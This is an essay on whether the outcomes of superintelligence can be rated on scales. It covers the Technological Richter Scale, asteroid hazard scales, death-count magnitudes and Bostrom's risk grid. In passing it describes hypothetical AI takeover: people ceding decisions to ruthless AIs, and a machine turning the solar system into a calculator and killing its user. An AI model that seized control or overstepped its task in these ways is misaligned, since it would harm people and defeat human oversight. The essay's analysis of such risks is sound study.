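# Can the outcomes of superintelligence be rated on a scale?

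## What it means to rate an outcome

A rating scale assigns numbers or levels to things so that people can compare them. Seismologists rate earthquakes, meteorologists rate hurricanes, and a growing number of researchers, companies and forecasters rate the possible effects of artificial intelligence on the world. The hardest case for them is superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some writers think its effects, good or bad, would be beyond the top of any scale.

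An outcome is a way the world could turn out, considered apart from how likely it is. In one outcome, AI ends up as a useful office tool. In another, flourishing people fill a galaxy. In a third, there are no people at all. The question is whether one scale can rate all three.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban, describes systems that can outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires more: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues stress that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that it might still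 fail to cure ageing or restore the climate. Because both definitions concern only ability, calling the outcomes "off the scale" requires a further argument about what that ability would do to the world.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. She gives the examples of a world dictatorship that never ends and a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. Either could be about as bad as extinction, even though people would survive. Humanity will also die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out too early. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the opposite an existential eucatastrophe, an event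 that at least roughly doubles the value of humanity's prospects.

### Size, value and probability

When people rate a future, they tend to conflate how big the change is, whether it is good or bad, and how likely it is. A scale may measure one or more of these.

Earthquake magnitude measures only size, so a magnitude 7 earthquake gets the same number under an empty desert as under a city. The Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, also doesn't measure whether the change is good or bad. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz expects a technology at the top level to turn out either very good or very bad. Severity tables combine size with badness but leave out probability. For instance, the levels in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) run from harm to individuals, through catastrophes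 that affect roughly a tenth of humanity, to existential risks. Expected value, defined below, accounts for an outcome's size, whether it is good or bad, and its probability.

Mixing up the questions makes ratings easy to misread. Someone who gives superintelligence the highest possible score for size may be looking forward to it, and someone who calls it a low risk may think the outcome would be appalling but is improbable.

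Badness and probability are harder to separate than they seem, as an example from Greaves shows. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is about a 1% chance that somebody will one day overthrow it. If we judge the takeover by how history turns out, it was an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasts, and nobody alive at the time can be sure that it will. If we judge it by the prospects just after the takeover, it was a catastrophe immediately, because nearly all the probability had moved onto terrible futures. Greaves tentatively leans towards the second test. If a scale of outcomes uses "existential catastrophe" in that sense, the rating already depends on probabilities.

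### Kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). It sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed before the scale stops serving its purpose. The more changes a scale allows, the less its numbers mean and the less arithmetic they support.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The usual example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. The gap between 3 and 4 has no particular relation to the gap between 9 and 10, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Survey ratings are often ordinal too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Renumbering the levels in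 the same order doesn't change which outcome is the median, but it can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose policy A is certain to lead to a level 3 outcome, and policy B has equal chances of leading to level 1 or level 4. B averages 2.5, so A looks better. If we renumber level 4 as level 10, the order stays the same but B averages 5.5, so A looks worse even though the outcomes and their chances haven't changed.

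On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, so averages make sense. But 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, which are no longer in a ratio of two to one.

Ratio scales, such as length, have a true zero. An object that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in metres, and every ordinary kind of average can be used.

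On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor. For earthquake magnitude, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS), each whole step means ten times the measured wave amplitude and about 31 times the energy. Logarithmic scales appeal to people who want to rate very large effects because they cover an enormous range with a few numbers. But averaging the levels can lead to a very different amount of worry than averaging the impacts, even though both calculations are correct. Suppose nine forecasters put a technology at level 5 of a scale with tenfold steps and one puts it at level 10. The average level is 5.5. But if level 5 stands for an impact of 1, level 10 stands for 100,000, and the average impact is about 10,000, which is level 9.

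Stevens adds that only quantities on a ratio scale may properly be converted to logarithms. Amplitude is on a ratio scale, but it is much less clear that the goodness of a future is, since that would require a true zero (a future neither good nor bad) and a meaning for "ten times as good". Negative numbers also have no real logarithm, so a single logarithmic scale cannot run from terrible to wonderful. It can measure size alone, or use separate branches for good and bad.

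Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rules in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complaining that people who apply his categories today overlook long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that researchers often average ordinal data and learn something from it. This is a fair defence of averaging when the levels are roughly evenly spaced, but a weak one for a scale whose top level may include the end of humanity, because the result can depend on whether that level is numbered 4 or 10.

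### Utility and expected value

Decision theorists put unlike outcomes on one scale by giving each outcome a number called a utility. They assign these numbers so that better prospects have higher expected utilities. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and its expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

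The three futures from the start can serve as an example. Set extinction at 0 and the flourishing galaxy at 100; both choices are free. To place the office tool, ask a person what odds would make them indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble between the other two. Say the answer is a 60% chance of the galaxy and a 40% chance of extinction. The gamble is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

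so the office tool gets 60. Now offer this person a project with a 90% chance of the galaxy and a 10% chance of extinction. Its expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90,

and 90 beats 60, so the person should take it. A more cautious person, indifferent only at 95%, would put the office tool at 95 and turn the same project down. Doubling every number and adding ten alters neither choice, which makes utility an interval scale.

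A person who can name such odds can therefore rate all three futures on one scale. Some people would refuse any chance of extinction, however small, if the alternative were a safe and decent world. The method doesn't work for them, because no finite set of numbers fits that preference.

Expected value also makes the definition of existential catastrophe more precise. Greaves favours defining it as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured as the gap between that future and immediate, painless extinction. Suppose, using the first person's numbers, that humanity is headed for the office tool, at 60, but the dictatorship takes over. Life under it is worth 2, with a 1% chance of escape back to 60. The expected value falls to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 60, or about 2.6, a loss of about 96%. That exceeds the 90% threshold Greaves mentions and the 50% threshold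 Greaves also considers reasonable. Because the definition compares gaps, it needs only an interval scale, which doesn't require a true zero of value.

### Four ways a scale can fail

A person who calls superintelligence "off the scale" may be making any of four objections. Each requires different evidence, and resolving one may not resolve the others.

**The top category lumps together very different cases.** The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes by wind speed into five categories, and the fifth has no upper limit. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, argue that this conveys danger less and less well as the climate warms and the strongest storms get stronger, and they explore adding a category 6. *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived* reports that Robert Simpson, who helped invent the scale, saw no point in further distinctions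 because a few seconds of wind above about 155 miles per hour would wreck a building however well it was engineered. According to the article, the distinctions now matter because builders in places like southern Florida have since put up sturdier structures.

The same disagreement arises over superintelligence. Many who expect it believe that either humanity fails to align AI with its interests and permanently loses power, or it succeeds and AI solves everything else. If they are right, a scale with two levels is enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they are wrong, and that much also depends on things other than alignment. Among bad outcomes, Grey and Segerie class futures with astronomical amounts of suffering as existential risks, in the same top level as a painless extinction, although many people would think them far worse. To show that the top category is too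 broad, a critic has to show that cases within it differ in something the scale's users care about.

A scale can also become inaccurate at its high end even if it has no top category. According to USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, some older earthquake magnitude scales misjudged the size of very large earthquakes. Seismologists turned to measures of the physical event itself. Michigan Tech's *How Do We Measure Earthquake Magnitude?* describes only one of these, based on how far a fault moved and the force needed to move it, as accurate for earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above. Seismologists could fix the problem because there was a physical quantity to measure. It is much harder to say whether there is any comparable quantity for the value of a future.

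**Some outcomes have no reference examples.** People often use a scale by comparing technologies with familiar ones, judging one to be about as big as the printing press and another to be nearer to the credit card. Nobody can do this for an outcome unlike anything in history, such as an existential catastrophe, which has never happened to humanity. This is less of a problem for a scale based on a formula. Seismologists know what a magnitude 10 earthquake would mean without having recorded one, since its amplitude would be ten times that of a magnitude 9. But if examples alone define the levels, adding a number at the top doesn't explain what that level means. The relevant evidence is about whether people who must judge without examples still agree with each other, and whether they can tell large outcomes from larger ones.

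**The outcome has several aspects with no common unit.** Hurricane Katrina was a category 3 storm by wind speed, but it caused more than 1,800 casualties and $125 billion of damage, mostly through flooding. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* reports that storm surge accounts for 49% of deaths in US hurricanes, rainfall for 27% and wind for 8%. Hurricanes are still the easier case, because surge, rain and wind all kill people and can be compared by number of deaths. The fears that the Future of Life Institute lists include extinction, but also economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, which no count covers. Some writers keep the aspects separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, uses a grid with one axis for the scope of a risk and another for its severity, but a grid leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.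 A single scale would require people's trade-offs between the aspects to be steady enough to supply a common unit. Whether they are is partly an ethical question, which surveys can't answer.

**Expected value becomes infinite or undefined.** This problem affects prospects, because every outcome may have a finite value while the sum of those values, weighted by probability, does not. If value has no upper limit, there can be an endless series of possible futures, each half as likely as the one before and twice as good. Each future then adds the same amount to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. If there is also a matching series of ever worse futures, the sum has no definite value. A longer scale doesn't help, because the scale already has room for every outcome. Whether the objection holds depends on the mathematics and on whether the value of a future has an upper limit.

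## The Technological Richter Scale and the claim that superintelligence goes past its top

The claim that superintelligence is off the scale can be taken most literally for the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which stops at 10. At least one writer has suggested adding an 11. Silver, best known for election forecasts, introduced the scale in *On the Edge*, a 2024 book about gamblers, investors and other professional risk-takers. Survey researchers have since used the scale for expert forecasts.

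### The ten levels

Silver's scale is logarithmic, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, so each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below. Higher levels are also rarer, just as magnitude 6 earthquakes happen about ten times as often as magnitude 7s.

| Level | What an invention must do | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exist as a half-formed idea | A thought in the shower |
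| 2 | Work for its inventor, who never spreads it | A family's own way of brining a chicken |
| 3 | Enter the official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Find somebody who will pay for it | A product on sale |
| 5 | Succeed commercially and matter in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disrupt its field, with some effects outside it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Rank among the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
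| 8 | Disrupt all of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Change the course of human history for good | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begin a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI that takes over humanity's dominant position |

Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd entry. They have little effect on daily life in a country that a superpower protects, but Silver includes them on expected-value grounds, as the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. This brings probability into a scale that otherwise rates only size, which makes a large difference for AI. If each level is ten times the one below, a technology with a 10% chance of reaching level 10, and no effect otherwise, has the expected impact of a 9. In *It's time to come to grips with AI* (January 2025), Silver wrote that AI will be at least a high 7 or a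 low 8 even if progress disappoints. That rating leaves out the chance that misaligned AI ruins civilisation, which Silver puts in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10%. If that outcome counts as a 10, the rule that places nuclear weapons at level 9 would put AI between 8.7 and 9 for this risk alone.

Silver also charted how well or badly AI might turn out at each level, with even odds of a good or bad outcome at level 10. Mowshowitz finds the chart too pessimistic about the lower levels. If AI stays at level 7, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an at least substantially good result above 90%, and at level 8 the chance of an extraordinarily good one above 70%. At level 10, though, Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse than even.

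### From level 8 to level 11

Mowshowitz's argument for a rating of 10 or more starts from the least exciting case, in which progress stalls with models about as capable as GPT-5. (Mowshowitz made the argument in 2024, when the best models were at GPT-4's level.) Even then, AI would reach 8.0 once people had learned to use it properly, and about 8.5 with improvements that Mowshowitz considers very likely, such as another tenfold fall in costs and better software around the models.

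The next step in the argument is that any substantial progress beyond this puts AI in the 9s. An AI at that level would probably be a superintelligence, or could help people build one, so a 9 would soon become a 10. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI reaching 9 and stopping there.

Mowshowitz rates superintelligence at least a 10, even if humans stay in control and get what they hoped for, because making something smarter than ourselves is a bigger change than fire or agriculture. One could also argue for 11, since superintelligence would change the destiny of the universe and not only that of Earth.

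The starting point was controversial in 2024, when only 45% of respondents to Mowshowitz's Twitter poll agreed that GPT-5-level models would inevitably be at least as big as the internet. Models have since passed that level. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November 2026. But the TRS rates effects on society, which lag behind the models' abilities. In January 2025 Silver guessed that AI tools added about 5% to a day's productivity. By August 2026, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) put the gain in building forecasting models at about 30%. Jasmine Sun, the journalist he was talking to, had just spent ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan, where she found that most people used ChatGPT for emails and funny pictures and few thought it essential to their work. AI may well be on its way to an 8, but the models' abilities don't prove it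 has reached one.

Rating superintelligence an 11 is also a problem because level 10, as Silver words it, has no upper limit. A technology that remakes the galaxy also alters the fate of the Earth, so it is already a 10. An 11 needs its own definition, and Mowshowitz's remark suggests one based on how far the technology's effects reach. That definition doesn't fit well on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or 10^11. If transforming the surroundings of each star counted as much as transforming the Earth, a technology that did it for the whole galaxy would belong 11 levels above a 10, at level 21. If 11 just means "more than 10", it ranks the technology above a 10 without measuring how far above.

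### Will AI stop at level 8?

Mowshowitz complains that most people who expect AI to turn out fine are really arguing that it won't reach level 10, and that the debate would be clearer if they said so. Silver takes the possibility of a 10 seriously. In the 2025 ChinaTalk interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would astonish everyone fairly soon and another 25% that it would do so in one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI being a very important technology, bigger than the internet or the car, that still doesn't fundamentally change how human affairs work. Since the internet and the car are both 8s, that sounds like a high 8 or perhaps a 9.

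Among the sceptics' arguments, Mowshowitz gives most credit to diminishing returns, the idea that AI might get expensive faster than it gets useful, so that progress would flatten out. By late 2026 the debate had turned to whether AI can speed up AI research, with each improvement making the next one come faster. The step from 9 to 10 depends heavily on the answer. In September the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued against such a feedback loop in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case in four points: AI could automate only short pieces of the research, each gain in ability would add less speed than the one before, further acceleration would require exponentially more computing power and money, and progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

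Later evidence weakens the last of these points. In November the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, measured by scores on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. The report doesn't undermine Naam's other points. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude from an economic model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, where it went from unreliable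 four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November 2026, Mowshowitz forecast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. In his view, every intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that if this trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Pinker's objection works well against an all-knowing machine but less well against level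 10, which doesn't require one. Humans came to dominate the planet even though their abilities were uneven and they too had to learn by observation and experiment.

In the August 2026 conversation, Silver also said that AI could not quickly take over all human work while politics carried on as normal. Either there would be upheavals on the scale of the American and French revolutions, or the forecast must be wrong because it describes an impossible world. Silver didn't claim to know which. By November, Silver (2026) was calling it insane that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were racing towards superintelligence without a plan they were confident would control it.

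If AI stops at about 8, it fits well within the TRS and can be compared with familiar inventions. However, this only makes a superintelligent outcome less likely and doesn't help to rate one. The sceptics also can't ignore the top of the scale unless they think superintelligence is almost impossible, because with tenfold steps, a 1% chance of a 10 has the same expected impact as a certain 8.

### Very good or very bad

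Silver shares Mowshowitz's view that a level 10 result would be either very good or very bad. Steve Newman, who normally argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, writes much the same in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. Newman uses "Richter 10.0 AI" to mean three things together: AI that can do nearly anything people can, including work that needs taste and judgement; robots about as good as people at physical tasks; and big advances in materials and manufacturing. He thinks there is a strong case that people will build it within 50 years. It might lead to a galactic utopia or to an orderly world of machines with nobody alive to enjoy it, and either future would be a 10.0.

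Mowshowitz expects nothing in between because he thinks whatever is smartest would soon control the future. He argues that people who compete with each other would have to hand more and more decisions to ruthless AIs, and that humans would survive only if several things went better than expected. This is an argument for a bad result, but it doesn't rule out mixed ones, such as a world where AI runs everything and people live in comfort without any say. Newman allows that other scenarios are possible.

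People may also disagree about which outcomes are good, so two people can agree that an outcome is a 10 but put it at opposite ends of Silver's chart. Silver described the AI industry's bet as a 10% chance of destroying all value in the universe against a 90% chance of a utopia where nobody has to work, then said the utopia wasn't appealing either.

History offers little help in calibrating the top of the scale. Silver lists no past invention at level 10. Newman counts one earlier event, the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, but it wasn't an invention, and it went very well for humans and very badly for many other large animals. This single case supports the idea that a change of dominant species is enormous. It can't show how much bigger a 10 is than a 9, let alone calibrate an 11.

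### Ten times what?

A bigger difficulty is that Silver never says what quantity increases tenfold from one level to the next. Only his examples define the levels, and people disagree about where even familiar technologies belong. A disagreement of one level amounts to a factor of ten. Silver puts blockchain, the record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s, but Mowshowitz thinks it is a low 6 at best and no more important than the microwave oven, which Silver rates as a 6. Silver rates credit cards as a low 7, and Mowshowitz thinks they could plausibly be an 8.

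One of the two ways Mowshowitz tried to settle the matter was a series of polls in which people chose the more important of two technologies. Blockchain lost heavily to various level 6 technologies, microwaves lost heavily to genuine level 7 technologies, and electricity beat the internet and cars, although Silver puts all three at level 8. Such polls can rank technologies but can't measure how far apart they are, and voters have no experience of superintelligence to compare with their experience of existing technologies.

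The other was money, which would at least give a scale definite steps. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, against a total market value of about $2 trillion for cryptocurrencies. On these figures the microwave is 2.25 times as important, which is only about a third of a level. Mowshowitz argues that the true gap is much wider, because the microwave has other benefits and the market value is inflated. The comparison also sets a benefit that has built up over decades against the price of an asset on one day. Still, better data could narrow a dispute about monetary value, which can't be said of a dispute about which technology is "more important".

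The one thing people could count in Silver's levels is how often a technology reaches each one. A 6 makes the shortlist for technology of the year, a 7 is a leading invention of its decade, and an 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, so the waiting time grows tenfold with each level. If the pattern continued, a 9 would come about once in a thousand years and a 10 once in ten thousand. That fits surprisingly well with Silver's definition of level 10, which mentions the current geological epoch, because that epoch began about twelve thousand years ago. Even an 11 would then make sense, as an event that happens once in a hundred thousand years.

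But an invention's rarity doesn't measure its impact. The second most important invention of a century might matter a tenth as much as the first, or nine tenths as much. Seismologists measured the size of earthquakes separately from their frequency, so they could discover that larger ones are rarer. Silver defines the TRS levels partly by rarity, so the fact that higher-level inventions are rarer isn't evidence that impact differs by a factor of ten between levels. Superintelligence might also make frequency unreliable for setting levels by producing a century's worth of inventions in a few years.

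### How seismologists replaced Richter's scale

Charles Richter's 1935 scale uses the logarithm of the largest swing an earthquake produces on a standard instrument, corrected for distance. Silver describes it as a measure of energy and calls a magnitude 7 ten times more powerful than a 6. The factor of ten is right for ground motion, but energy rises by a factor of 10^1.5 (about 31.6) at each step. From magnitude 6 to magnitude 10, the motion grows by a factor of 10,000 and the energy by a factor of a million. A seismologist can say which of the two is meant, but there is no way to choose between such figures for the TRS because nobody has said what it measures.

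Richter's scale is one of several older scales that fail for very large earthquakes. His instrument responds mainly to fast vibrations. A larger earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault over a longer time, and beyond a certain size most of the extra energy goes into slow waves that hardly move the needle, so the readings level off at around 7. This levelling off, where cases that differ greatly in size get about the same score, is called saturation. A later scale used slower waves, with a period of about 20 seconds, and levelled off a little above 8. It gave about 8.3 to both the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the much larger Chilean earthquake of 1960.

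In 1979 Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori published a replacement, the moment magnitude scale. It starts from the seismic moment, M0, which is the area of fault that slipped, multiplied by the average distance it slipped and by the stiffness of the rock. With M0 in newton-metres, the magnitude is

Mw = (2/3) × (log10 M0 − 9.1).

The Chilean earthquake had a moment of about 2 × 10^23, which has a logarithm of 23.3, so its magnitude is

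(2/3) × (23.3 − 9.1) ≈ 9.5.

For San Francisco the moment was about 9 × 10^20, with a logarithm of 20.95, and the magnitude is

(2/3) × (20.95 − 9.1) = 7.9.

Two earthquakes that the older scale rated as equal are therefore 1.6 levels apart on the newer one. The Chilean earthquake's moment was more than 200 times as large as the other's, and the energy differed by roughly the same factor.

Moment magnitude has no top level, and the only limit on it is how much fault the Earth has to break. Hanks and Kanamori chose the formula's constants so that the new numbers would roughly match the old ones for moderate earthquakes, where the old scales worked, which let people keep their sense of what a 6 was like and extend it to larger earthquakes.

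The same repair for AI would need a quantity that people can measure for known technologies and that keeps growing for unknown ones. One candidate is the effect on several measures of human progress, which *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses to compare past technological changes. The industrial revolution stands out even on logarithmic axes, and no single technological change has had as broad an effect on all the measures. Another candidate is the amount of research done. In a scenario from Newman's essay, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and begin to build more robots, doubling their number every year. After ten years there are about 10 million. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots and as many digital minds, which do about a million times as much research as humanity does. On a scale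 where each level means ten times as much research, that is a rise of six levels, and the scale can have higher levels still.

A scale like this would avoid saturation, at least for size, because it could rate a superintelligent future without running out of numbers. People would need to agree on which quantity to measure, since research, energy use and economic output needn't rise together.

It couldn't rate how good that future is. The machines in Newman's lifeless world might do as much research as those in the utopia and get the same score. Moment magnitude, similarly, doesn't measure an earthquake's effects on people and buildings. Seismologists use a separate intensity scale for those, and in its classic form that scale does have a top, level XII, at which the damage is total.

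## Scales built for catastrophes and where they stop

Unlike the Technological Richter Scale, some scales rate only catastrophes, so they cover at most the bad outcomes of superintelligence. They are still useful here because their designers had to decide how to handle the worst cases, including the end of humanity.

### Asteroids and the background rate

Astronomers rate asteroid threats on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy it would release. According to NASA's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, a 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area, and a 7 means an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe. Scores of 8 to 10 are only for collisions that are certain to happen, and a collision rated 10 could threaten the future of civilisation. The highest score so far is a 4, which the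 asteroid Apophis held for four days in 2004.

Level 10 covers every certain collision above about 100,000 megatons of TNT. The impact that most scientists think killed off the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons, a thousand times as much, and would also score 10. Grouping such different impacts together does little harm in practice, because astronomers designed the scale to tell the public how worried to be, and people wouldn't need a finer distinction at that level.

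Specialists did want finer distinctions, mostly among the many small threats that score 0. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, objected that whole-number levels hide large differences and that a collision gets the same score whether it is 90 days or 90 years away. They also found that the Torino scale plays down very large impacts, compared with simply multiplying each impact's energy by its probability. Their alternative, the Palermo scale, compares each possible impact with the background rate, which is how often objects of at least that energy hit the Earth anyway. The score is

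PS = log10( P / (f × T) ),

where P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen and f is the background rate per year. For an energy of E megatons, they set

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8).

According to NASA's page *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a score of 0 means that an asteroid's risk of hitting equals the background risk, which is the chance that a random object of at least its size will hit. A score of −2 means the asteroid's risk is 1% of the background risk, and +2 means it is 100 times the background risk.

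The asteroid 2024 YR4 can serve as an example. IAWN (2025), the international network that issues asteroid warnings, put the peak probability that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. CBS News reported an estimate that it would explode with the energy of about eight megatons. The background rate for that energy is

0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 per year,

or one impact in about 176 years. When the probability peaked, in February 2025, there were about 7.8 years to go, so the score was

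log10( 0.031 / (0.0057 × 7.8) ) ≈ −0.2.

The asteroid was therefore about 70% as threatening as the background. Within days, further observations cut the probability to 0.004%, and the score fell to about −3.

The score depends heavily on the background rate. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, put the average time between impacts of this size at about 5,000 years, compared with 176 years in the formula. With that rate, the asteroid's peak score would have been about +1.3, or 20 times the background risk.

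The Torino scale relies on background rates too, though less explicitly. Chesley and colleagues note that its boundaries account for the usual rate of impacts of each size, and NASA's descriptions of the top three levels include how often such collisions happen. The rates also help people interpret a score. Farnocchia points out that if asteroids like 2024 YR4 hit the Earth once in 5,000 years, one with a 1% chance of hitting should turn up about every 50 years.

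Superintelligence has no background rate, because nobody has ever built one. Setting the rate to zero would make the Palermo formula divide by zero, so even the slightest chance of a catastrophe would get an infinite score. That score would reflect only the lack of precedents, not the size of the catastrophe. A terrible event can also get a low score if events like it are common enough. Chesley and colleagues calculate that the large asteroid Eros, which has about a 5% chance of hitting the Earth over the next few billion years, scores only −2.2, because the Earth can expect several impacts of that size in that time.

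Astronomers can also use an asteroid's orbit to calculate its probability of impact, then refine the estimate with more observations. Forecasters have no comparable data for superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

### Counting deaths

A scale based on deaths doesn't need a background rate. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson gave every deadly conflict a magnitude equal to the base-10 logarithm of the number of people it killed. A single murder has magnitude 0, and a war that kills a million people has magnitude 6. The Second World War, with roughly 70 million deaths, has a magnitude of about 7.8.

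About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If something killed all of them, its magnitude would be

log10(8,200,000,000) ≈ 9.9.

A scale of deaths therefore has a top, only about two levels above the Second World War on Richardson's scale. His scale doesn't lump cases together at the top, because no event could kill more people than are alive.

However, Richardson's magnitude would be 9.91 both for a disaster that killed 99% of people and for one that killed everybody. The two are close if only deaths matter, but the first would leave 82 million survivors who might rebuild and have descendants. The magnitude leaves out everyone who would have lived later. It also can't rate a world dictatorship that lasts for ever without killing anyone, since zero has no logarithm.

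### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, tried to cover both kinds of loss. He described a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability, and used the first two to draw a six-cell grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
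| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers both death and outcomes that leave people permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. One of Bostrom's examples for an individual is a lifetime prison sentence. A permanent world dictatorship can therefore fall in the same category as extinction. A Nazi-style empire that lasted only ten years would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups, but endurable for humanity as a whole because it could eventually recover.

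The grid ends at its most severe cell, global and terminal, which Bostrom divides into four kinds of disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into anything much more advanced. A "shriek" is an advanced future that realises only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses nearly everything we value. These categories describe how the future is lost, not how much of it is lost, so they don't make a finer scale.

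Superintelligence also makes the definitions hard to apply. Bostrom's bangs include a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. But the machine is an intelligence from Earth, and it survives. Whether this counts as extinction depends on whether we accept the machine as humanity's successor.

In 2013, Bostrom published a larger version of the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Its scope axis extends beyond global to trans-generational harms, which affect many generations, and pan-generational harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. Each axis also has a further step in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity, which leaves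 room for outcomes larger or worse than the end of humanity.

Genocide is hard to place in both versions. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that people who commit genocide try to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, which would match Bostrom's definition of a permanent loss of potential. That definition requires the loss to be drastic for humanity as a whole, and Bostrom could reply that most genocides, however terrible, don't cause such a loss. But the objection reveals a flaw in the 2013 axis, which treats duration as a step beyond global reach. A genocide kills people on a local scale, but its effects are permanent, and no single step on the axis describes both.

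### How many lives extinction would prevent

Bostrom added the generations because he thinks most of the loss from extinction lies in the future, and his 2013 paper estimates how much. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10^9 people × 10^9 years / 100 years = 10^16.

Bostrom's lower estimate assumes that people settle other planets and comes to 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives of 100 years. His higher estimate assumes that most future minds run on computers and comes to 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 such lives.

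If we counted each life that extinction would prevent as a death, extinction would rise from 9.9 on Richardson's scale to 16, 32 or 52, depending on the estimate. A logarithmic scale can handle numbers this large, but the three estimates are up to 36 levels apart, while everything from a single murder to the death of everyone alive fits within 10 levels. The rating would depend almost entirely on assumptions about space travel and digital minds, which nobody can check today.

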